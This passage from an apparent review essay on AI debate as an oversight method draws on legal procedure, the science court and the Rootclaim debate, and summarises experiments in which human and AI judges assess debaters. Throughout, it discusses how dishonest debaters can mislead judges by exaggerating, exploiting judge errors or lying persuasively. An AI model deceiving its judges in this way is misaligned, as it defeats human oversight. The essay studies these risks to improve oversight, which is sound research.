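Each kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts, so opposing partisans did not tell the judge more overall, but they made a weak case look stronger. Lind and colleagues see this as a safeguard in case the first facts the lawyers find are unrepresentative. If those facts are representative, though, the judge will underestimate the stronger side. In an AI debate, the side with less evidence is often the dishonest one, so its extra effort could make a false answer look better supported than it is.

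In their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave like the students in the experiment. A lawyer with many clients may settle a weak case and spend the time on a better one. An AI debater with an assigned answer has no other case to work on, so in this respect the experiment may describe AI debate better than it describes lawyers.

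In an earlier experiment, published in 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation protects a judge from bias. Students heard 50 statements about a similar tavern fight, 25 of which supported self-defense. Half the students had first heard about a series of cases in which such violence was mostly unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. Some students heard all the statements from one person, and others heard them from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer.

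For students with no prior expectation, the number of speakers made no reliable difference. Students who expected guilt were more likely to convict when one person presented everything. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what an advocate tells them but accept a neutral presenter's statements less critically. They also report that the last speaker had more influence on the verdict, which is a reason for debate designers to vary the speaking order.

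Damaska accepted these results but pointed out that they don't measure accuracy, because the case had no correct verdict. The students who followed their bias may have been right. The students also had to take all 50 statements as true, so the experiment resembled closing speeches rather than the testing of evidence. A judge in an AI debate has to work out which statements are false, which nobody in this experiment did.

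In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues reported later experiments that did give people something to uncover, because one party knew a damaging fact. If the opponent knew nothing of the fact, more of the truth came out when the judge asked the questions, but if the opponent had some clue to it, adversarial questioning worked better. This matches the early debate trials at OpenAI, where honest debaters could do little about a flaw they could not locate.

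Judges sometimes have to decide what to infer when the decisive fact is never disclosed. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that an arbitrator does better by hearing interested parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. If a tenant claims to have paid the rent but shows no receipt, that counts against the claim, because a tenant who had a receipt would show it. An investigator who finds no receipt cannot be sure whether it never existed or the search missed it. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used their experimental data to test whether the two procedures treat an undisclosed fact differently, as Shin predicted. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that the two advocates in Shin's model have two independent chances to learn the truth and the investigator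 has one, which may explain some of the advantage of hearing advocates.

### Fairness and accuracy

The clearest result of this research is that people like adversarial procedure. In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, participants stood trial for imaginary business espionage, some believing they were guilty and others believing they were innocent. Both they and the observers preferred the adversarial trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose it over three alternatives, although French and German courts do not use it. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, describes this preference as invariable, whatever procedure people are used to.

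Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when their lawyer was on their side, and when they could choose the lawyer. Observers' satisfaction depended only on the number of lawyers. None of these preferences depends on whether the court reaches the right verdict. A guilty defendant may reasonably feel better treated with a loyal lawyer, who may also help them escape conviction.

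Diamond and Zeisel had further doubts about the comparison. The participants were students, and the inquisitorial trials were sometimes a parody of real ones, with a judge who controlled everything. In real European trials, lawyers argue for their clients and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments may therefore show only that people dislike having nobody to speak for them. Finding AI debates fair might help people accept the verdicts, but it would not be evidence that the verdicts are correct.

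### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that opposing experts argue scientific questions before neutral scientists. A task force set up under President Gerald Ford turned the idea into a detailed plan in 1976, and journalists named it the "science court". Each side would list the factual statements it considered relevant to a public decision. A referee would identify the statements both sides accepted and try to settle differences over wording. The sides would then argue about the rest and cross-examine each other before scientists from outside the disputed field. According to *Science Court Experiment*, the court would not recommend policies. For example, it could estimate how many cancers a power plant would cause, but would leave others to decide how many were acceptable.

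Allan Mazur, a sociologist who served on the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that about 250 people attended a meeting on the plan. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a full trial. But Jimmy Carter became president that month, his administration had other priorities, and the trial never took place.

Mazur tested the referee's part of the procedure in a dispute about high-voltage power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a hospital in Syracuse, believed the electric and magnetic fields around the lines could harm people. Four other experts had argued the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had testified in the same hearings over three years but had almost never dealt with each other directly. Mazur wrote to all of them and passed their lists and criticisms back and forth.

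Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) describe the exchange in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. Marino and Becker began by claiming that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that power-line fields are likely to do so, and that nobody can show any likely effect to be harmless. Most of the other experts called these claims vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no threshold, and refuting the first and third claims would mean proving that no effect or danger exists.

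Mazur and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. To disprove it, the juice's defenders would have to rule out every possible illness. They could report only that they had found no harm so far, which might make people more worried about apple juice. A claim with a precise number can also be hard to disprove. One opponent of supersonic aircraft proposed the statement that exhaust fumes would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which would be true even if the reduction were tiny.

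Marino and Becker's second list was much easier to test. They claimed that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in four respects: growth, stress, the working of the heart and nervous system, and behavior. They named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. One of the four experts still found the list almost impossible to judge, because Marino and Becker could always propose another measurement if these showed no difference. He suggested listing all the measurements in advance and specifying the strength of the field. Two others thought the list was clear enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment.

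The exchange settled one point. Marino and Becker had believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have biological effects, but he told Mazur that he did not think this. The two sides still disagreed about whether the lines affected people in any of the four respects. No judge heard the arguments, because the experts who defended the lines refused to take part in a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others feared that a hearing would give Marino credibility or might contradict the National Academy of Sciences.

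Mazur and colleagues call the attempt largely successful, though they were themselves the referee and one of the two sides. The attempt shows that written criticism can make opponents replace a claim that nobody could refute with one that a study could refute. AI debaters would have the same reason as Marino and Becker to start with vague claims, and a referee who rejected those claims before the debate began might make the judge's job much easier.

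Kantrowitz later ran hearings at two universities, on chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defense plan. From these trials and his own, Mazur concluded that experts disagree about fewer facts than anyone, including the experts, expects. But existing knowledge could never resolve the few disputes that remained, usually because nobody had the right data. He therefore decided that the science court did not need judges, only a list of what the experts agreed on and a shorter list of what they did not.

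This conclusion rests on a handful of informal trials, all on politically contested subjects with little good data. Where it holds, it is a serious problem for AI debate, because a judge who must name a winner will do so even when nobody knows the answer. Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side always had to be pushed into one. AI debaters can't refuse to take part, but the companies and governments that choose which questions are debated may have similar motives.

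### The Rootclaim debate

A dispute about the origin of COVID-19 produced something close to a science court. Rootclaim, a company founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, answers contested questions by estimating the probability of each piece of evidence under rival explanations. It had concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Wilf had a standing offer to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions and to debate anyone in front of judges both sides accepted. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a blog post about the debate, reports that Peter Miller, who thought the virus had passed to people from animals, took up the offer in the blog's comments. Another challenger spent a year trying to agree with Wilf on judges.

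The debate took place over video in three rounds, each on a different aspect of the question. In the second, the biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin argued Rootclaim's case on the genetic evidence. Each round had opening statements of about 90 minutes, followed by shorter exchanges and questions from the judges. The two sides shared their slides ten days before each round and answered written questions two days before, so the judges had time to study the arguments. One judge was trained in microbiology and the other was an applied mathematician, and they knew much more than the typical judge in a debate experiment. In February 2024 both decided in Miller's favor, and each gave written reasons.

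Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, objected that when the judges could not tell which side was right, they ended up with something like an average of the two sides' probabilities. In Wilf's account, Rootclaim had deliberately been generous to the other explanation and avoided extreme figures, while Miller had not.

Suppose there are two pieces of evidence, one supporting each explanation, and that a judge who cannot choose between the two sides' figures averages them on a logarithmic scale.

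| | Cautious side's figure | Bold side's figure | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a laboratory leak | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Evidence for an animal origin | 10 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 316 to 1 |

The two pieces of evidence cancel out on the cautious side's figures, but the judge's averages of both sides' figures favor an animal origin by 316 to 3.2, or about 100 to 1. The bold side gains just by exaggerating. AI debaters would also learn to exaggerate if they learned that judges average.

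Wilf's objection is a fair warning about this method, but it doesn't show that the verdict was wrong. He lost the debate, and in his account of how the judges reasoned he assumes that his own cautious figures were better. Extreme figures can also backfire. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a follow-up on the same blog, reports that Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously and that many readers had held them against him.

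We can't measure how accurate such judges are from this debate, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. People who believe in an animal origin will think the procedure worked, while those who believe in a leak will think the better debater won. Even proof that the judges were right would be weak evidence that debates of this kind work, because a correct verdict is only 1.4 times as likely from a procedure that is right 70% of the time as from a coin toss.

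### When one person can convince a group

A court can also have several people discuss a case before they decide it, and some debate experiments combine the verdicts of several judges. Whether discussion helps depends largely on whether someone with the right answer can show that it is right.

In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for a group member with the right answer to convince the others. The group has to share a system of ideas, such as the rules of arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong have to understand enough to recognize the right answer, and the member who is right needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it. When students solved mathematical problems in groups, one correct member was usually enough for the group to get the right answer.

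Results from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, show how large the effect can be. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E alone or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone got a version of the task right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

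If 9% of individuals can solve the puzzle, only about 40% of such groups should include someone who can. Discussion must therefore have done more than spread an answer one member already had, and some groups did find a solution that no member had started with. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier found in 2014 that the member with the right answer to problems of this kind nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident, so confidence does not explain the result either.

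This is encouraging for AI debate where it can narrow a dispute to a step as clear as the card with the 7. But a judge who could not answer the question alone may also be unable to recognize the right answer, as Laughlin and Ellis's condition requires. In addition, the students all wanted to solve the puzzle. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2020) argues in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* that people who share an aim can exchange reasons without being adversaries, even if they disagree at first. A student who sees the point about the 7 can admit it, but a debater who has to defend the 4 will try to confuse the judge.

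When nobody can demonstrate the answer, a group's decision depends more on how many members favor each side at the start. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first votes of 225 American juries for their 1966 book *The American Jury*. In about nine out of ten cases with a majority on the first vote, the verdict matched that majority's vote. The majority may usually have been right, since all the jurors had heard the same evidence, but a lone juror who was right would seldom have prevailed.

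Groups can also fail when pooling what they know would make the answer obvious. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, so that each saw only a few, about 18% did. The students had no reason to hide anything, but they mostly talked about what they all already knew. No one had the job of finding and repeating the facts in the best candidate's favor, as an advocate would.

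## Experiments in which people judge debates with known answers

In debate experiments, researchers assign one debater to each of two answers and count how often a judge picks the right one. They compare this accuracy with the judge's accuracy with no help or under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### Why the comparison matters

In the data from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people ended up right after 60% of consultancies, ten points below debate. Their accuracy depended heavily on whether the consultant argued for the truth. They were right in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when the consultant did, and in 86 of 230 (37%) when the consultant argued for a falsehood.

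If an adviser is right with probability *p*, and people respond as they did in this experiment, the people's accuracy will be 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*). An adviser who is right 70% of the time gets them to 70%, the same as debate. One who is right 90% of the time gets them to 79%, nine points higher than debate, although debate did ten points better than the actual consultants. This calculation is rough, because a model may argue more convincingly for an honest mistake than for a lie it was told to tell.

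Debate's win over consultancy is evidence that an opponent protects the judge from an expert who may be lying. It is much weaker evidence that someone with a reasonably reliable AI model should add an opponent. The second situation is common because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the supervisor of a released model is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer.

### Stories the judge has not read

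The first experiments to measure how accurately people judge debates were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people who knew a long text a hard question about it and asked them to write short arguments for the right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that neither a single round of arguments nor a second round of replies significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In the first experiment, judges were more accurate when they saw passages that people had picked out from the text, which suggests that they needed evidence more than argument.

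Michael and colleagues tested debate under more favorable conditions. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that debaters couldn't pass off invented ones as real. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or to lose a few points by continuing. In some sessions, GPT-4 debated in place of people.

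| Who argued | Judge right after debate | Judge right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

The judges started at about 50% accuracy, and every format improved on that. With human debaters, accuracy was ten points higher in debate than in consultancy, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Given the sample size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 21 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same few people judged many debates and the researchers added consultancy only four months after they started collecting debates. The GPT-4 samples show no advantage for debate, but they are even smaller, too small to rule out an advantage of ten points.

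Judges did well in GPT-4's consultancies partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the human consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

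Many of the mistakes in debates look avoidable. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in a third the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing which side they favored. Better debaters and more patient judges should reduce such mistakes. But more skilled debaters would also be better at lying, and these human debaters may not have found the best ways to deceive.

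Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story but had copies of GPT-4-Turbo do all the arguing. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training period. They based the selection on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so it did not use the correct answers.

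| Judges | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate | With the story to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 92% |

The figures for people after debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments, an average of about 240 for each of four procedures. In two of the procedures the judge could question the debaters or the consultant, and in the other two the judge read a transcript. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in both cases, and questioning the debaters made no difference to accuracy. That many judgments give a fairly precise estimate for these 47 questions, but they are a small sample of the questions someone might ask. The unaided figure comes from a separate run with 24 other questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate.

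Still, after reading at most 900 words of argument, people who had never seen the story did almost as well as people who had read it. This is the best result for debate in any of these experiments, but it depends heavily on the quotations. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote, because free argument mainly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Of 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

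### More persuasive debaters

AI debate would train models to persuade a judge, so it matters whether better persuaders help the judge or mislead them. Khan and colleagues tested this by creating 20 debaters of varying skill. They used four models, varied how many drafts each wrote, and in some versions had the model criticize and revise its own drafts. A tournament then gave each debater a rating like a chess player's. The rating was based only on who persuaded the judge, so the researchers could calculate it without knowing the right answers.

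All the debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was largest for the best debaters. So when copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. With consultants, the judge was less accurate if the model was more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, so choosing among drafts mostly improved their defense of wrong ones. In a debate, the opponent improves at the same time and can expose the more convincing lies.

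Those results come from AI judges. With human judges, the researchers tested only two weaker debaters, which produced lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo. The two did about equally well with people, although AI judges had rated one much higher than the other, so AI judges' ratings don't perfectly predict what persuades people. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters fits the same pattern. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change is statistically significant on its own.

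The trend also may not hold for future models. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and had to rewrite the instructions to make this less common. Developers had trained these models to be honest. A model without that training might gain as much from practice at lying as from practice at telling the truth.

### When the judge sees everything

When debaters can read a story that is hidden from the judge, they help partly by giving the judge missing passages. Supervising an AI system that reasons better than its supervisor is a different problem, because the supervisor may have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations with AI models as judges.

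They sampled 128 questions from each of nine question sets. For three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one of them included images. For these six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

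Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. When the article was hidden, it also beat the unaided judge, though not a judge who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The comparison with the unaided judge suggests that debate works mainly when debaters can reveal information the judge lacks, a limit that the comparison with consultancy doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They add that developers train models to answer questions directly, not to judge debates, which may put debate at a disadvantage.

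In a fairer kind of consultancy, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge was just as convinced by its wrong answers as by its right ones. In the matching version of debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. The judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. Debate is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong. If the model is nearly always right, an opponent who always has to object could cause more judging mistakes than it prevents.

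Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the requirement that the critic object. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition there was no critic, and the first model argued for its own solution. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They averaged each judge's score on right solutions with its score on wrong ones, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything.

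In three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, even though it came from a model that solved more of the problems, and it made no difference to the score. So a critic helps a judge only when it can recognize errors the judge would miss.

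The judge also has to check what the critic says. In the successful pairs, the judge nearly always worked through the problem for itself. In one of the failed pairs, it did so in at least 67% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to at most 31%, because the judge had started summarizing the argument instead of checking it. Both conditions were unmet in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

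This hypothesis would account for much of the earlier pattern. When only the debaters have read the story, they can easily tell which answer is right and the judge can't. When everyone sees the same problem, the debaters may have no such advantage. They may also have lacked it in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with expert-level questions, where debate helped model judges no more than a list of the two answers would have. Elasky and colleagues caution that their condition may not carry over directly to debates with assigned answers.

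In the three successful pairs, the critic's first statement provided all the benefit. Khan and colleagues likewise found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, in which replies narrow a long argument to one step that the judge can check, but the experiments hardly test that theory because the judges read the whole exchange and choose a winner on their overall impression. A result such as 88% therefore measures how well people weigh two short cases.

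### Judges who already have an opinion

The COVID-19 experiment had 68 judges, recruited through an online survey site, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o argued for and against specific claims, citing reference material, and the judges could question it over three rounds. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less effectively than surgical masks.

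| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% (232 sessions) | 63.4% → 55.9% (227 sessions) |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% (216 sessions) | 59.3% → 64.3% (221 sessions) |

Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, a statistically significant difference. For skeptical judges, the difference was five points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Both groups gained seven points from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. When the consultant argued for a falsehood, mainstream judges ended up right 29% of the time and skeptical judges 47%. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts are also slower to trust an adviser. A direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to debate and consultancy was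 inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The 448 debates also amount to fewer than 448 independent observations, because each participant judged about nine of them on average. And the experiment is a milder test of strong beliefs than its subject suggests. The skeptical judges were almost as accurate as the mainstream ones before hearing any argument, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would get a specific claim right. The results for people who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer are better evidence of how debate affects strong beliefs. About a third of them switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though this difference was not statistically significant.

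Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had developed an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. This let them recruit roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Each participant then answered a more specific question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported research into them. Participants then read a single debate or consultancy about the specific question and answered it again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

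The study reports 507 participants. Eighty took part in consultancies and 92 judged a debate alone. Another 89 judged a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. The percentages for the other conditions imply that about 127 people discussed the debate with one another afterwards and about 105 discussed it with two AI models. These figures add up to slightly less than 507.

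Of the 92 people who judged alone, 38 were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. In consultancy, where people heard from a single confident adviser, 16 of 80 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

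Samples of this size are large enough to show that debate corrected more people than it misled, but too small to show much about how accurate the judges became. The final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is consistent with random guessing. The debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, with a margin of error of 15 points. Comparing how much each group's accuracy changed gives debate an advantage of 19 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 36. Neither comparison is ideal, because the groups started ten points apart.

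People who began with a false general belief improved most, from 9 correct out of 45 to 20, but more than half still ended up wrong. This improvement is modest given how bold some of the falsehoods were. In the supersonic example, one debater described Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied that no such aircraft had ever worked reliably. The judges could not look anything up and had no verified quotations, so they had to choose between two confident assertions. In the story experiments, judges could at least be sure that quoted sentences were real.

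Eighty-nine participants answered a different question afterwards, which tested whether the lesson of a debate carries over. For example, someone convinced by the first debate that supersonic airliners existed might do better on a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference well within chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary debates. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

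Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. Before debate, most were right more than 84% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but had no significant effect on four other large models, including Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false general belief. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer of the resulting errors, while GPT-5.2 made more. A model playing a role may not revise its answers as a person would, so the role-playing results are weak evidence about prejudice in human judges.

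### Several judges

A panel of judges could make debate more reliable if its members make different mistakes. It might also make judge hacking harder, since a debater who has learned to exploit one judge's errors would have to fool several. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

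Carro and colleagues did something similar with much less accurate judges. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counted each group's majority answer. That answer was correct for 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant and were the largest in the study.

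Much of this improvement comes from how majority voting works. If three people decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 42.5% of the time, so adding voters on a question that misleads most people would make the majority less likely to be right. Voting therefore magnifies a change that takes people from below 50% to above it. In these 72 groups, the individual members gained 13 points and the majorities gained 19. The researchers formed the groups after the experiment, and other groupings of the same people might have given somewhat different results.

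Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Groups do far better on logic puzzles, where one member can demonstrate the answer to the others, which nobody could do here.

AI panels had similar trouble. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Using seven copies instead of three did not help, presumably because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges differed in both their underlying model and the character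 they were told to play, so we don't know which difference mattered.

### Where debate has helped

The table gives the difference that debate made in percentage points, where the studies allow it.

| Study | Questions | Debaters' advantage | Judges | Debate compared with no help | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Long texts | Had read the text | People | No significant gain | Not tested |
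| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Stories | Hidden text | People | About +34 | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Stories | Hidden text | People | About +28 | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories | Hidden text | People | About +28 | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories | Hidden text | AI models | +28 | +22 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Articles | Hidden text | AI models | Better | Better |
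| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, logic, science | Usually greater ability | AI models | Little or no gain | Better |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 | Knowledge and references | People | +7 | +10 |
| Carro and colleagues | Technology | Knowledge | People | +16 | +9 |
| Carro and colleagues | Technology | Greater ability | AI models | Mixed, from −25 to +6 | +2 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
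| Elasky and colleagues | Code and puzzles | Greater ability | AI models | Not the main comparison | +7 to +16 in three pairs, none in two |

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in most of the experiments with human judges, whatever the subject. Its lead over judging without help varied much more. That lead was close to 30 points where the debaters could show the judge genuine passages from a hidden text, and between 7 and 16 where they drew on general knowledge. For AI judges that could see the whole problem, it was often close to zero and sometimes negative.

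Information asymmetry alone may not explain this, because the experiments changed several things at once. People judged stories and factual claims, about which the debaters knew something the judges did not, while only AI models judged the mathematics, code and logic puzzles. People might do better than models on such problems because they may be more willing to check a step themselves, or they might do worse because they cannot follow the steps. The physics trials at OpenAI came closest to testing this, but they did not measure accuracy. Having people judge Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, with and without the critic, would more directly test the situation for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

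## Sincere, assigned and trained arguers

In most debate experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Scientists in an adversarial collaboration choose their own side, and most still believe in it when the project ends. A devil's advocate falls between these, arguing against a group's plan because the group asked for objections. An AI debater also argues for an assigned answer, but its developers may then train it on a great many debates that reward only winning. No human has been trained this way, so human experience may be a poor guide to how such a debater would behave.

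### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Management researchers have studied two ways of assigning disagreement. Suppose a company's planners recommend building a factory abroad. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the plan and its assumptions without having to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone starts from opposite assumptions, for instance that foreign demand will fall, and builds a rival plan for the group to compare with the first. Experimenters often compare both methods with an "expert" approach, in which the group only receives the planners' advice.

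Charles Schwenk combined the results of these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research had found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than the expert approach. The expert approach resembles consultancy, except that the planners are not told to defend a wrong answer half the time. So an assigned critic can apparently be useful even when the adviser means well.

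Sincere critics seem to be more useful still. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one held the assigned view, knew that another did not, and did not know what the third believed. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates, including the one who held the assigned view.

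Sincere and assigned dissenters can have different effects even when they say the same things. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a similar experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had prepared. Two of these people agreed with the participant on a low award, and the third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that the third person was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both groups read the same arguments, so only their beliefs about the speaker could make a difference. Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier study, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's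 *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

A judge in an AI debate knows that at least one debater may be pretending, and might think less carefully as a result. But the judge has a different task from Nemeth's participants, who had to come up with ideas. Someone choosing between two answers can use a genuine quotation from a story whether or not the debater who found it is sincere. The student debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment argued for assigned answers, and judges still did better with them than with a single consultant. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, adds that the judges were better calibrated after debates, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often they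 were right. Sincerity probably matters more when the judge can't check any of the evidence.

An insincere opponent can also change people's opinions. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on subjects such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot, and the rest wrote essays. Among those who argued with the chatbot, people defending their own view moved about a fifth of a standard deviation further toward the other side than people arguing against it. Hearing the chatbot's objections apparently changed opinions more than making the other side's case did. The experiment did not test whether people moved toward the truth.

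### Models arguing for and against their own beliefs

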